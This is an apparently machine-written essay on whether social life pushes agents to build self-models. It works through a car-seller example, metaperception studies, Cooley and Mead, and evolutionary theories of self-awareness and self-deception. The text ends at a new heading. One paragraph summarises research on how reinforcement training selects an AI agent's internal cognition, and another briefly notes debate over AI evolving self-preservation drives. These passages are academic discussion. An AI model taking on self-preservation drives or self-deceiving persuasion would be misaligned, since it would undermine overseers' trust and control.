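# Modeling how others see oneself: does social life push agents to build self-models?

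## What it means to model how others model oneself

A self-model is an agent's representation of itself, which it uses to predict or guide its own behavior. A gambler who leaves her bank card at home before going to a casino is using a self-model, because she expects that she would overspend and acts on that expectation. Psychologists, philosophers and sociologists disagree about why people have self-models. Some think the reason is social life. An animal that lives among others of its kind does better if it can predict what they will do, which depends partly on how they see it. They argue that to predict the others well, the animal has to work out how they see it, and that in doing so it begins to model itself.

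Some writers make a historical claim, that social life pushed humans to build self-models. Others go further and suggest that any agent, including a computer program, will need a self-model once it has to bargain, cooperate or persuade. These claims are very different but easy to confuse, and an example about selling a car helps to keep them apart.

### The seller's problem

A woman is selling a used car and cares only about how much money she can expect to make. She can ask 8,000 without a warranty. A buyer who trusts her will accept, but one who doesn't will walk away, and she will then get 6,000 elsewhere. Or she can include a warranty. Any buyer will then accept, and she will make 7,200 after paying for the warranty.

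Let p be the probability that the buyer trusts her. The offer without a warranty is worth 8,000p + 6,000(1 − p), or 6,000 + 2,000p. That beats 7,200 only when p is greater than 0.6.

So the seller can reduce the whole social side of her problem to one number, the probability that a buyer will accept her offer. She doesn't need to know why buyers trust her, whether they are right to, or what sort of person she is. If seven of her last ten buyers accepted an offer like this, she can use 0.7 as her estimate, and a ten-line pricing script could do the same.

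In a variant of this case, she still asks 8,000 with no warranty but promises to pay for any fault that turns up in the first month. Nothing enforces the promise, and keeping it would cost her 500 on average. The buyer accepts only if he expects her to keep it. He is a good judge of people and predicts correctly with probability q, whether she will keep her word or break it. If she will keep it, the offer is worth 7,500q + 6,000(1 − q) to her. If she will break it, she makes the sale only when he misjudges her, so the offer is worth 8,000(1 − q) + 6,000q. At q = 0.9, these values are 7,350 and 6,200. Offering the warranty would bring her a sure 7,200, so she should make the promise if she will keep it and offer the warranty if she won't.

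To work out which of these she is, she has to predict what she will do in a month, when she has the money and the buyer is on the phone about the gearbox. Facts about the buyer can't settle this. Even if she decides now to keep her word, the decision is only useful if it will hold, and she has to predict that about herself too.

But with these figures, and a buyer who does at least as well as a coin toss, the forecast changes her best choice only if q is above 0.8. Below that, she should offer the warranty whatever she is like. Even above it, if she had already made the same promise to fifty buyers, she could look up how many accepted and what the repairs cost her instead of predicting herself. She needs to predict herself when the buyer's judgment tracks her conduct closely and her past dealings don't cover the new one.

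Economists study the same structure as the "trust game". *Disclosure of belief–dependent preferences in a trust game* (Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 320 subjects in which two partners start with a shared pot of 2 euros. The first partner can dissolve the partnership, leaving each with 1 euro, or continue, which doubles the pot to 4 euros. The second partner then either shares the pot equally or takes everything. He is in the position of the seller after the sale, and his choice can depend on what he thinks his partner expected of him. If he dislikes letting people down, he will be more willing to share the more he thinks she was counting on him. If he cares about repaying kindness, the effect reverses, because trusting him was kinder if she expected little in return.

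Attanasi and colleagues measured both motives with a questionnaire about how much the second partner would hand back under different expectations. The dislike of letting people down was more common. When the first partner saw the answers, pairs with a highly guilt-prone second partner showed more trust and more sharing. These were one-shot games for a few euros, so the size of the effect may not carry over to used-car sales. But the result complicates the seller's forecast, because what she does next month may depend on what she then believes the buyer expected. To predict herself, she may have to predict how she will think he saw her.

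### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Mindreading, which psychologists also call theory of mind, means attributing beliefs, desires and other mental states to others. The seller does it when she concludes that the buyer is worried about the gearbox. A second-order belief is a belief about what someone believes about another mental state, such as the seller's belief that the buyer thinks she wants to be rid of the car. In *I in an other's eye*, the computer scientist Dix (2017) shows how quickly these layers multiply, using a 1970s pop song about a man who knows that his girlfriend doesn't know that he knows that she knows he has caught her cheating. Almost nobody can keep track of the words, but the video, in which she spots his reflection in a washing machine, is easy to follow.

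Economists count orders of belief a little differently. In the trust game, they call a player's belief about whether her partner expects her to share second-order, although sharing is an act and not a state of mind. The stricter count is more useful here because it picks out the beliefs in which the seller represents the buyer as thinking about her mind.

A metaperception is a person's belief about how another person perceives them. The seller's estimate of p is roughly a metaperception. Many metaperceptions involve no second-order belief ("he thinks I'm tall"). In *Do People Know How Others View Them?*, the psychologists Kenny and DePaulo (1993) argue that people should be highly motivated to track someone's impression of them when they believe their outcomes depend on that impression, which would make the weaker party in a relationship the keener observer.

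Motivation doesn't guarantee accuracy, though. Kenny and DePaulo reviewed eight studies with 569 subjects, in which people met several partners and guessed how each partner saw them. They conclude that people mainly consult their own view of themselves and assume that others share it, rather than watching their partners' reactions and updating. Subjects thought they made much the same impression on everyone, but their partners often disagreed about them. Subjects' ratings of themselves also correlated strongly with their guesses about how people in general rated them, at 0.51 or higher after correction for measurement error.

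If this is right, people use a self-model to solve even the easy version of the seller's problem, but that doesn't show the problem requires one, since a tally would be enough. The correlation could also arise in the reverse direction, if people base their view of themselves on what they think others see.

Later work has qualified this. *Self-, other-, and meta-perceptions of personality*, a study of workplace well-being, cites findings that people have some insight into how others view them beyond what they believe about themselves, especially for visible traits such as extraversion. Elsaadawy, Carlson and Borkenau (2024), in *Are some people more accurate than others about the unique impressions*, studied 292 American and 208 German students. They found that some people are better than others at judging how particular friends or relatives see them, and that these people vary their guesses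 from one friend to another. An earlier test among new acquaintances found no such differences in skill. The seller is dealing with a stranger, so the number in her head is probably closer to her general reputation than to this buyer's opinion.

This research reveals little about how people develop the ability to model how others see them. *How Well Do We Know How Others See Us?* (2026), a systematic review, collected 93 studies, of which 88 were cross-sectional and 60 relied on students in higher education.

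### Four grades of self-representation

The two versions of the seller's problem call for different amounts of self-representation, and "self-model" is too loose a word to mark the difference. It helps to distinguish four grades, from least to most demanding:

- A **reputation record** is a stored value for how others rate an agent. The seller's 0.7 is one, and so is the star rating beside a trader's name on an auction site, if the trader's software uses it to set prices.
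- **Self-prediction** is forecasting one's own actions, including in situations one is not now in. The seller does this when she asks herself whether she will pay for the gearbox.
- **First-person (de se) representation** is representing something as being about oneself, not merely about an individual who happens to be oneself. Suppose the seller reads that buyers distrust account 4417, and has forgotten that 4417 is her own account. She has learned something about herself, but she won't change her price until she realizes who it is.
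- An **integrated self-model** is one self-model that persists over time and serves many tasks. The seller may know that she puts off unpleasant phone calls, and draw on that same knowledge when she promises repairs, picks a job and plans an apology to her sister.

An agent can reach one grade without reaching the next. For example, a chess program predicts its own behavior every time it works out its reply three moves ahead, and we can explain how it does this without assuming that it has first-person thoughts.

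A reputation record covers only part of what people usually mean by a self. *The Origins of Self* (Edwardes, 2019) distinguishes seven selves, including the self that others believe me to be, the self that I believe myself to be, and the self that I want others to believe me to be. The buyer may think the seller is careless, while she thinks she is honest and wants to be seen as an expert. A record of ratings captures at most the buyer's view. To notice that his view is wrong, or to try to change it in a particular direction, the seller needs something to compare it with.

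### Origin, function and requirement

The origin claim is that self-models arose historically from social demands. Edwardes defends a version in which awareness of others came early and is widespread among primates, while awareness of self came from people sharing their models of one another. Each of us, on his account, builds a self-model out of the models of us that other people offer. In Dix's more gradual account, creatures first react to what is around them, hunters then learn to predict their prey, and early humans go on to predict other humans, who are predicting them in turn. At that point each human has a model of himself as seen by someone else, which becomes a self-image once the other person is dropped from the model.

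Dix concedes that this sort of reasoning can't prove anything, because thought leaves no fossils. It can at most supply a chain of small steps, each of which would have been useful at the time. That requirement does constrain a theory, but more than one chain could satisfy it.

The function claim says that self-models are for social prediction. It is separate from the origin claim, and Dix accepts the origin without the function. He calls consciousness of self an "accident of sociality", a by-product of modeling other people. Nor can one infer an origin from a present use. Dix points out that eyes are good for reading computer screens, but that is not why trilobites had them. There are also other candidates for the function. *Self-Awareness Part 1* (Morin, 2011), a review of the psychological literature, lists inferring other people's mental states among the effects and functions of attending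 to oneself, alongside self-evaluation, self-knowledge and self-regulation.

The requirement claim, the strongest of the three, is that any agent facing these social demands must form a self-model. It doesn't follow from the other two, even together. If feathers had first evolved for flight and had never served any other purpose, bats would still fly without them. Similarly, human self-models could have arisen from social life and serve only social purposes, while some other agent met the same demands without a self-model. The requirement claim could also be true if the origin claim were false, for example if our ancestors already had self-models for controlling their bodies before social life required them.

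A claim that an agent needs a self-model also has to specify which grade of self-model it needs. The first version of the seller's problem requires a reputation record at most. The second requires self-prediction, under the conditions given above. Neither shows that she needs an integrated self-model, though it is natural to imagine her with one.

Dix suggests that his account could guide the design of artificial agents even if human selves developed in some other way. That is reasonable, but the account only gives engineers a method to try and doesn't show that no other method would work.

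### What "pressure" means

Writers on this subject often say that social life puts "pressure" on agents to model themselves. The word can refer to at least three processes. In evolution, it means selection, in which animals that predicted their companions better left more descendants. In machine learning, it usually means reward. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behavior more likely and tends to preserve whatever internal machinery produced it. In engineering, it may mean only that a designer adds a self-model because it is useful.

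An agent's reward does not fully determine how it produces its behavior. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* analyzes how training selects among the "cognitive patterns" that could drive an AI system's behavior, using the example of a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a score from a second model. The analysis considers both the consequences of each pattern and its implicit prior, which is roughly how likely training was to produce that pattern in the first place. Suppose a bargaining program could earn the same reward by using a table of past acceptance rates or by forecasting its own conduct. The reward would then give no reason to expect the program to forecast its conduct rather than use the table.

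Design is even further from natural selection. *The Selfish Machine* disputes AI researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that AI systems will evolve drives for self-preservation and dominance, as animals did. It argues that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it, and that AI development looks more like domestication. Similarly, a good account of how self-models evolved in primates wouldn't settle what developers' choices will produce in AI systems.

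A claim that social life requires self-models could take the form of a selection theorem. In *Selection Theorems*, Wentworth (2021) proposes looking for results about what kinds of agent natural selection, machine-learning training or economic profitability will favor across a broad class of environments. One existing example is the Good Regulator theorem, by which, roughly, a good controller of a system must be a model of that system. Wentworth grants that the existing theorems have holes. A theorem about self-models would have to specify the environments and how much self-representation an agent needs in them.

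### The main views

The oldest social theory comes from Charles Horton Cooley and George Herbert Mead, who thought that people build the self from how others respond to them. Evolutionary accounts treat self-awareness as an aid to living in groups. Attention schema theory, from neuroscience, holds that the brain keeps a simplified model of attention and applies it both to itself and to others. By contrast, some theorists think that self-knowledge comes first, and that people understand others by imagining themselves in their place. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio starts from the brain's model of its own body, which is older than both self-knowledge and the understanding of others.

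These views differ on whether modeling others comes before knowing oneself, and whether an agent must grasp that a belief is about itself before it can act on that belief. They also leave open how much self-knowledge an agent needs to manage a reputation, and whether programs that negotiate, cooperate and persuade face the same demand as people do.

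## Cooley and Mead: the self built from other people's responses

The American sociologist Charles Horton Cooley thought that much of what people feel about themselves comes from what they imagine others think of them. In *The Looking-Glass Self*, Cooley (1902) breaks this into three steps. A person imagines how he appears to someone else, imagines how the other person judges that appearance, and then feels something like pride or shame. Suppose the woman selling her car hurries past a question about the gearbox. She imagines that the buyer noticed, imagines that he thinks less of her for it, and is ashamed.

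Cooley points out that a mirror has no counterpart to the second step, because it shows people how they look, not how others judge them. His evidence for that step is that people's feelings about the same act change with the audience. A man will boast to one acquaintance about a sharp business deal that he would be ashamed to admit to another. The deal is the same, so the difference in feeling has to come from the judgments he expects.

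Cooley claims the three steps only for "a very large and interesting class of cases". But he also thinks that any sense of "I" involves some reference to other people, however vague, and his examples for this broader claim are weaker. He says a miser enjoys his hidden gold only because he is aware of the people over whom it gives him secret power, and that we don't think of our livers as especially ours until they hurt and we want sympathy. A castaway with a bad liver would presumably still think of it as hers. Cooley could answer that she is imagining a sympathizer, but then it is hard to see what could count against his claim.

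### How Mead's mechanism works

Cooley assumes that people can imagine what is in other minds. George Herbert Mead, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, tried to explain how they acquire this ability and how a self results. His best-known account is *Mind Self and Society*, which an editor compiled from records of his lectures. Its wording may not always be Mead's, but the papers he published himself contain the same main steps.

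Mead starts with two dogs about to fight. One moves to attack, the other reacts to the beginning of that move, and the first changes its attack in response. He calls this a conversation of gestures. Each dog adjusts to the other, but neither has to take account of itself. Boxers and fencers often act the same way.

Mead thinks a self becomes possible when a gesture affects the animal that makes it in the same way it affects others. Most gestures don't do this. A dog can't see its own bared teeth and presumably isn't frightened by them. But people hear their own words much as their listeners do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead* gives the example of shouting a warning to someone about to cross a busy street. The person who shouts implicitly has the same response to the words as the person who hears them. Mead calls such a gesture a "significant symbol".

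Speakers can then use the response they feel in themselves to decide what to say next. For example, someone starts to make an unpleasant remark, realizes that it is cruel, and stops, because he has reacted to himself as another person would. Mead accepts that deaf people can build a self from hand signs, so sound isn't essential.

Children extend this through play. A child offers himself something as a shopkeeper and buys it as a customer, or arrests himself as a policeman. He says something in one role and answers in another. But he moves between roles on a whim, and nothing connects them.

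An organized game ties different roles together. Mead's 1925 paper *The Genesis of the Self and Social Control* uses the example of a child playing first base. He has to be ready for a throw from the field or from the catcher, so his own play depends on what several other people are about to do. He needs to have all their roles in mind, at least roughly, and the rules define how those roles fit together.

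Mead calls this organized set of attitudes the "generalized other". For a ballplayer it is the team's attitudes, but it can also be those of a whole community. When a man says "this is my property", he relies on an attitude that everyone around him shares and that he also takes toward their property. A dog will fight for its bone, but Mead doesn't think it takes the other dog's attitude or appeals to a right. Someone who has absorbed the generalized other can judge himself by a standard that isn't any one person's.

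This part of Mead's account comes closest to an integrated self-model, because the same attitudes guide a person in many situations. He doesn't think the integration is ever perfect. People discuss politics with one friend and religion with another. He also describes a professor of education who disappeared and later turned up in a logging camp, having forgotten much of his former life. Mead thinks a self's unity depends on how well the social groups behind it fit together.

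Mead's idea that speakers arouse the same response in themselves as in their listeners doesn't always hold. He admits that it often fails for emotional speech, since a bully isn't trying to frighten himself, but it also fails for much strategic speech. When the seller says that the gearbox is fine, she wants the buyer to relax, but if she is lying, she won't feel reassured herself. She has to anticipate a response that she doesn't share, and she can't learn what it will be by listening to herself. Mead's mechanism therefore explains how people come to share the meaning of a word better than it explains how one person might deceive another.

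### The "I" and the "me"

Mead divides the self into a "me", the organized set of other people's attitudes that a person has taken on, and an "I", the person's response to them. A ballplayer knows that his teammates want him to throw the ball to a particular player. That knowledge is his "me", and the throw is his "I". According to Mead, neither the player nor anyone else knows in advance whether the throw will be brilliant or a mistake, and by the time he can look back on it, it has become part of the "me".

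So a person can know what others expect of her without being able to forecast what she will do. In the harder version of the seller's problem, she has to predict whether she will pay for repairs next month. Her "me" includes the buyer's expectation that she will pay, and perhaps her neighbors' opinion of people who break promises, but it doesn't determine whether she will pay.

Mead goes too far in saying that people don't know what they will do. He points out that our actions always differ slightly from what we anticipated, even when we are only walking. But a slightly wrong forecast can still be good enough to act on. The gambler who leaves her bank card at home doesn't need to know exactly how much she would have lost. Mead also says that you can't count on a young child, because what the child is at one moment doesn't determine what he is at the next, whereas someone with an organized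 self has a character. If that is right, taking on other people's attitudes should make people more predictable, presumably to themselves as well.

In Dix's more recent version, "me" comes before "I", but he uses the words differently from Mead. His "me" is myself as others see me, and "I" is myself as I know myself from the inside. On his account, people come to see themselves as having intentions and feelings by working out which ones others attribute to them.

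Dix argues that looking inward is harder than it seems. Experts, for instance, struggle to explain how they do what they do. This counts against assuming that self-knowledge takes no effort. But the difficulty may not extend to ordinary desires, since a mechanic who can't explain how she diagnoses an engine may still know that she wants lunch. Dix also concludes from research on child development that a sense of self and an understanding of other minds develop at least concurrently, which is weaker than showing that the sense of self comes first.

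### What adults think others think of them

Testing these ideas on adults means comparing how people see themselves, how they believe others see them, and how others actually see them. Cooley's theory requires a close link only between the first two, because he writes about an imagined judgment, and people can feel ashamed of a judgment nobody has made.

Kenny and DePaulo's review found a strong link between how people see themselves and how they think others see them. Kenny and DePaulo think that people assume others see them as they see themselves, whereas Cooley would say that people's self-image comes from how they imagine others see them. The subjects also believed that they made much the same impression on everyone, which fits poorly with Cooley's claim that the character of the person we imagine judging us "makes all the difference".

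This finding is less awkward for Mead. Someone who judges himself by the attitudes of a whole community might well expect a similar verdict from everyone he meets. But people who simply projected their self-image onto others would make equally uniform guesses, so the finding fits both theories. A better test would change what people believe others think of them and measure whether their self-views follow, then change their self-views and measure whether those beliefs follow. Studies that follow people over time could also show which belief changes first, but few exist.

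More recently, Elsaadawy and colleagues found that people can tell how one friend's view of them differs from another's. This gives Cooley some support, because it suggests they aren't simply projecting. Cooley's looking glass may work better among people who know each other well than among the new acquaintances in many experiments. But his theory also requires that people's beliefs about how others see them change how they see themselves, and knowing a friend's opinion doesn't show that someone has adopted it.

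Adults are a poor test of how the self begins. Mead thought that a self, once formed, could persist without other people, so that a prisoner in solitary confinement for life would still have himself to talk to. A man who projects his self-image onto strangers may have got that image from his parents when he was four.

Mead cites Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence of how the self begins. He says she recognized that she had no self until she could communicate with others through symbols. Her case is striking, but it is weak evidence. Dix notes that Keller was not deaf and blind from birth, so she had already spent time among faces and voices. She was also an adult describing a period when she had no words.

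### The circularity objection

The seller seems to need some self-awareness before she can imagine how the buyer sees her. Suppose she sees a woman in a shop window with a stain on her coat, and notices a man staring at the stain. She may correctly guess that he thinks the woman is careless, but she won't be embarrassed until she realizes the woman is her own reflection. If she must already be aware of herself to apply his view to herself, his view can't be what made her self-aware.

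Phenomenologists, philosophers who study the structure of lived experience, make a more general version of this argument. They hold that experience already involves a minimal kind of self-awareness, before any reflection. Someone with a headache doesn't first notice a pain and then work out whose it is. They add that people couldn't become self-aware merely by observing themselves as objects, because to recognize one of those objects as themselves, they would already have to know themselves in some other way.

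The objection applies most strongly to Cooley, because he starts with individuals who already imagine one another. In *Human Nature and the Social Order*, he describes society as "mental" and treats society and mind as aspects of one whole. Mead complains that, on this view, society exists only in individual minds. His own theory starts with behavior. Animals reproduced, protected one another and found food together before any of them had selves, and he thinks selves grew out of this cooperation.

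Mead gives a similar account of infancy in his 1912 paper *The Mechanism of Social Consciousness*. A baby reacts to smiles and frowns before she has any idea of herself. She comes to recognize other people by connecting their gestures with memories of how she responded. She then forms partial "me's" and, later, a whole self. Mead says the child imports this self from her experience of others rather than starting with a self and projecting it onto them. A parrot can also talk to itself, but it has no such understanding of others to import. If this is right, taking another's attitude begins as a bodily reaction and doesn't at first require the baby to think about herself.

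Mead also has an answer to the headache example. He agrees that only I can feel my toothache, but he doesn't count that private access as self-consciousness. A man running from a pursuer may be too absorbed to be conscious of himself at all. In *The Social Self*, Mead (1913) explains the sense people often have of watching themselves act as a further response to their own behavior, in which another "me" criticizes or approves. He notes that this sense disappears when they are absorbed in something else.

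This doesn't fully answer the objection. Phenomenologists can agree that the running man isn't thinking about himself and still say that he experiences the running as his own. The disagreement is partly about what to call "self-consciousness", but Mead's mechanism also has a gap. A man who hears a recording of his voice without recognizing it may respond as any other listener would, and responding that way doesn't make him aware of himself. For Mead's account to work, a speaker must somehow register that the voice he hears is his own.

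Something fairly simple might do this, such as a nervous system that distinguishes the sounds it produces from other sounds. It wouldn't need any idea of how others see the speaker. So other people's responses probably can't create self-awareness from nothing, but they could still be the source of much of what people believe about themselves, such as that they are generous, bad with money, or owed an apology.

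### What the theory supports

Of the report's three opening claims, Cooley and Mead give most support to the origin claim, although they mainly describe how a child acquires a self rather than how the capacity evolved. Mead says that selves appeared late in vertebrate evolution, and he suggests that the cortex made them possible by letting people hold back several possible responses at once. But he concedes that the brain's structure is too fine to show the changes, so he relies on behavior instead. He describes a way selves could have evolved but gives little evidence that they evolved that way.

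Neither Cooley nor Mead quite makes the function claim. For Cooley, the "I" is a social tendency that works to hold and enlarge its place among others, which has more to do with ambition than with prediction. Prediction matters more to Mead, who gives the example of a ballplayer who has to know what everyone else is going to do. But he puts at least as much weight on control, because a community governs its members' conduct through the generalized other.

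Mead's best-known statement is that a self could not arise outside social experience. This is easily confused with its converse, the requirement claim that agents in a society need selves. He asserts something like the requirement claim elsewhere, when he says that people can't act rationally without becoming objects to themselves and can't exchange goods without taking the attitude of the other party.

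But Mead also accepts that ants and bees have complex societies without selves, because their bodies suit them to different jobs. The ten-line pricing script from the seller's problem is another exception. It doesn't take anyone's attitude, yet it can make offers that buyers accept, although it depends on people who already understand what a sale is. Mead's argument would be stronger against a market made up only of such scripts, because no participant would understand property and something would still have to make them respect it.

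## The evolutionary case: self-awareness as an aid to social life

Mead thought selves appeared late in vertebrate evolution, but he didn't explain why natural selection would have favored animals that had them. Primatologists and psychologists later offered an explanation. They began with a theory of intelligence and only afterwards extended it to self-awareness.

In *Lemur Social Behavior and Primate Intelligence* (1966), the primatologist Alison Jolly reported that wild lemurs in Madagascar live in groups much like monkey groups, although lemurs are far worse than monkeys at solving problems with objects. She concluded that a complicated social life doesn't depend on being good at solving such problems, and suggested that primates became clever because they already lived in groups.

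In *The social function of intellect*, the psychologist Humphrey (1976) reached a similar view by asking what apes use their intelligence for. Apes reason impressively in the laboratory, but he knew of no wild chimpanzee that had used its full reasoning ability on a practical problem. He had spent two months watching gorillas, and thought they led the simplest lives of any animal in the forest, with plenty of food and few predators. Chimpanzees fish for termites with probes, but they learn how by trial and error or by copying. A researcher who tried it himself couldn't work out in advance which probe to use or where to push it, and did better by imitating an experienced chimpanzee. If natural selection reduces abilities that animals don't need, apes must need their intelligence for something other than practical problems.

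Humphrey thinks apes need their intelligence to deal with one another. An ape gains by keeping its group together, but also by outmaneuvering the other members, who are trying to outmaneuver it. What it knows about them soon goes out of date, partly because of its own actions. He compares this to chess, in which a player looks ahead along a branching tree of moves and replies. Since an ape's rivals belong to its own breeding population, any inherited gain in cleverness spreads and raises the standard that the next generation has to meet. He calls this a "ratchet". He thinks the most likely limit on it is time, because an animal that socializes all morning has to find food twice as efficiently in the afternoon.

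The theory later became known as "Machiavellian intelligence", after a 1988 collection edited by the psychologists Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten. The name is a little unfair to Humphrey, who says that sympathy restrains social animals in a way it doesn't restrain chess players. But it suits Byrne and Whiten's best-known observation, in which a young baboon saw an adult female dig up a corm, an underground plant stem. He looked around and screamed. His mother ran over and chased the female away, and he ate the corm.

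### Clever animals without self-awareness

The young baboon may have learned only that screaming near an adult with food tends to get him the food. He doesn't have to think about what his mother believes, let alone what she thinks of him. If he screams too often, she may stop coming, so it would help him to keep track of how often she has come lately, but that is only a reputation record.

The chess comparison goes one grade further, to self-prediction. A player who looks several moves ahead has to forecast her own later moves, and Humphrey says that social primates must calculate the consequences of their own behavior. A chess program also predicts its own moves, so the ratchet could explain why animals got better at predicting one another, and perhaps themselves, without explaining why any of them became aware of themselves. Early in the paper, Humphrey asks what an ape gains by recognizing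 its reflection in a mirror, but he never answers.

Flinn and colleagues (2005) object to theories that credit hunting or climate for self-awareness, because many other species hunt, live on savannas and went through the same changes of climate without developing "awareness of the self as a unique and social being". The objection is fair, but it also applies to social theories, since many other species live in groups. A social theory of self-awareness therefore needs a further step, and writers have proposed two very different ones.

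### Looking inward to understand others

In books and essays from the late 1970s on, Humphrey proposed that people are good at predicting each other because they can introspect. A woman who has been jealous knows how jealousy feels, what sets it off and what it made her want to do. When her sister's husband starts flirting with a neighbor, she can guess how her sister will react without having observed her for years, because she can use her own mind as a model of her sister's.

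On this account, self-awareness benefits an animal socially by helping it predict other minds in general, and what others think of the animal plays no special part. The self-model also comes before the model of others. Mead rejected this order when he said that children import a self from their experience of others.

Introspection predicts other people's behavior only to the extent that they resemble the person using it. A seller who would never buy a car without a mechanic's report will misjudge a trusting buyer. There are also other ways to make predictions. Someone who has watched enough jealous people could predict how the next one will behave without ever having been jealous. This step in Humphrey's argument therefore explains why a self-model would be useful for predicting others, but it does not show that an animal needs one.

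Humphrey has since changed his mind about which aspect of the self is central to his theory. In *The society of selves* (Humphrey, 2007), he accepts that people need to read each other's minds, but asks whether they also benefit from being ultimately closed to one another. In *Phenomenal consciousness* (Humphrey, 2025), his theory centers on sensation, such as the pain of a bee sting or the redness of a cherry.

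Humphrey's newer account starts with a primitive animal that wriggles toward or away from whatever touches it. Its descendants keep a copy of the commands for these reactions and use it to tell what is happening to them. Later, the commands stop producing movement and go instead to the brain's map of the body. This creates a feedback loop between motor and sensory areas, and he thinks these loops gave sensations their felt quality. An animal with such feelings begins to matter to itself. It then realizes that others probably have selves too, and that it can model their feelings by imagining itself in their place. He admits that the sequence is "something of a try-on" and at best partly right.

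Humphrey still holds that we understand ourselves first and others second, and that understanding others is a large part of the benefit. But group life now plays a smaller part in his account of how the self began. He suspects that felt sensation arrived with warm-blooded animals around 200 million years ago, and many mammals live mostly alone. Warm blood freed these animals from dependence on the weather, and raising body temperature from about 15°C to 37°C would have nearly tripled the speed of their nerves, which makes feedback loops easier to sustain. He also separates felt sensation from an older "cognitive consciousness", which brings together information from different parts of the brain so that an animal can weigh its options. He thinks bees, frogs and octopuses may have this without feeling anything.

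Humphrey's main evidence is blindsight. A patient known as DB lost half his field of vision after brain surgery but could guess the position and shape of objects there. DB was astonished and didn't regard the ability as his. Humphrey infers that a person with no felt sensations at all would have no sense of self. DB's case is weak support for this, because he had lost only one sense, on one side, and still had a sense of self. A newer patient, TN, weakens the inference further. Strokes destroyed his visual cortex on both sides, and he reports no visual sensations, yet he comments freely on what he perceives. Humphrey suggests that in patients like DB, normal sight on the good side may mask what they know about the bad side. But if that is why DB disowned his ability, his case doesn't show that people disown whatever they can't feel.

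### Seeing ourselves as others see us

In *Epigenetic Rules and Darwinian Algorithms* (1990), the biologist Richard Alexander agrees that consciousness evolved for dealing with other people. He thinks its main use is building scenarios, in which people rehearse what they might do, how others would respond, and what they would do next. Whether a tactic works depends on what their competitors and allies are doing, so people have to keep revising their tactics.

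The scenario involves self-awareness when people include themselves in it as others see them. Alexander says that a person can sometimes get ahead by changing how others see her, and that self-consciousness lets her observe their view of her first. He ends the argument with Robert Burns's wish for the gift "To see oursels as ithers see us", which Burns says would free us from many blunders.

The woman selling her car could use that gift before the buyer arrives. She pictures herself hurrying past the gearbox, sees that it would look evasive, and decides to bring up the gearbox herself. Unlike the baboon, she uses her idea of what the buyer will think of her to change what he thinks. In Alexander's version, modeling other people's views of oneself is the reason self-awareness evolved, while in Humphrey's it is at most one of the uses.

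The two accounts can still share a mechanism. To work out how she will look to the buyer, the seller might ask what *she* would think of someone who hurried past the gearbox. She would then be using introspection, as Humphrey describes, to get the benefit that Alexander describes. The accounts differ on which benefit led natural selection to favor self-awareness.

Alexander supports his Cooley-like picture with a reason that Cooley never gave, but his evidence for it is thin. He argues that other species have coped with every other kind of natural hazard without a human sort of consciousness, so humans must have evolved it to cope with one another. But as he concedes, no other species makes tools as elaborate as ours, and one could use the same reasoning to argue that consciousness evolved for toolmaking. He replies that planning with tools is a by-product of social planning. When people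 give examples of useful mental rehearsal, they tend to mention golf grips and surgical knots, and he suspects this is because nobody likes to boast of having outmaneuvered a friend. That may be true, but it lets him discount examples that would otherwise count against his view.

The rehearsing may not have to be conscious. Alexander himself cites the biologist J. L. Gould, who thinks that many animals try out alternatives in their heads, including outside social life, and that this doesn't seem to need consciousness. Dunbar and Alexander (2013), in *Evolution of Human Intelligence*, describe people as building alternative social strategies "consciously and unconsciously". If unconscious rehearsal works, awareness needs some further explanation.

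If self-awareness evolved to detect other people's opinions, the guesses in the studies Kenny and DePaulo reviewed suggest that it does so poorly. Alexander could reply that early humans, unlike many experimental subjects, spent their lives among people they knew well.

People may not have to do all this guessing about how others see them, because others often tell them. Edwardes's book builds on this, and its section on *The self-model* adds that the models people receive from others vary too much to merge into one, so people hold several self-models and treat one at a time as valid, depending on the situation. A man whose family thinks he is reckless and whose colleagues think he is cautious might act on the first view at home and the second at work. If so, social life could produce self-models without producing an integrated one.

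Alexander also says that computers have no analogue of consciousness because they have no interests of their own, and he compares them to domestic animals bred to serve human interests. This bears on the requirement claim, but an agent can face a social problem on someone else's behalf. If the seller hands the whole sale over to a program, the money at stake is hers, but the program still has to predict how buyers will interpret its offers.

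### Self-views that persuade

A self-model that evolved to influence other people needn't be accurate. Alexander thinks some mental processes stay unconscious because they help people deceive others by first deceiving themselves, an idea he shares with the biologist Robert Trivers. William von Hippel and Trivers set out the fullest version in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). Liars risk giving themselves away because they are nervous and have to keep track of both the truth and the story. Someone who believes her own story has neither problem. Von Hippel and Trivers argue that people therefore bias what they notice, remember and conclude about themselves toward whatever would help them persuade others.

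The seller's unenforced promise to pay for repairs shows how this could be profitable. Suppose she will break the promise, and the buyer can't foresee this but can tell, with probability q, whether she means what she says. He accepts if he thinks she does. With the same prices as before and q = 0.9, a knowing lie is still worth 6,200 to her. If she wrongly believes she will pay, he accepts with probability q, and the offer is worth 7,800 to her, which is more than she would make by keeping her word.

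The false belief is worth 2,000(2q − 1) more to her than the lie, or 1,600 here. It would hurt her elsewhere, for example if she set aside money for repairs she would never pay for, or if disappointed buyers talked to each other. Her self-model would help her sell cars even though it predicted her own behavior poorly.

One objection is that people are bad at spotting lies. In laboratory studies they are right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At q = 0.54, the seller's false belief is worth only 160 more than lying, so natural selection would have favored self-deception only weakly. Von Hippel and Trivers reply that these studies underestimate how well people detect lies in everyday life, because they mostly involve strangers telling unimportant lies to listeners who can't question them. Listeners who know the speaker and can ask follow-up questions should do better. This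 is plausible, but it makes the theory depend on the everyday detection rate, which is much harder to measure than the laboratory rate.

*Deception and self-deception* (2019), by Peter Schwardmann and Joël van der Weele, tested the theory more directly in two experiments with 688 people. After a hard test, the researchers told half of the subjects that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Those subjects became more overconfident in their private estimates of their performance. Raising people's confidence with partly random feedback also made them more persuasive. The prospect of an audience can therefore change what people believe about themselves within a single session. This supports the claim that social demands shape the content of self-models, but it doesn't show that they lead people to build self-models, because everyone in the experiments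 already had one.

### What brain size can and can't settle

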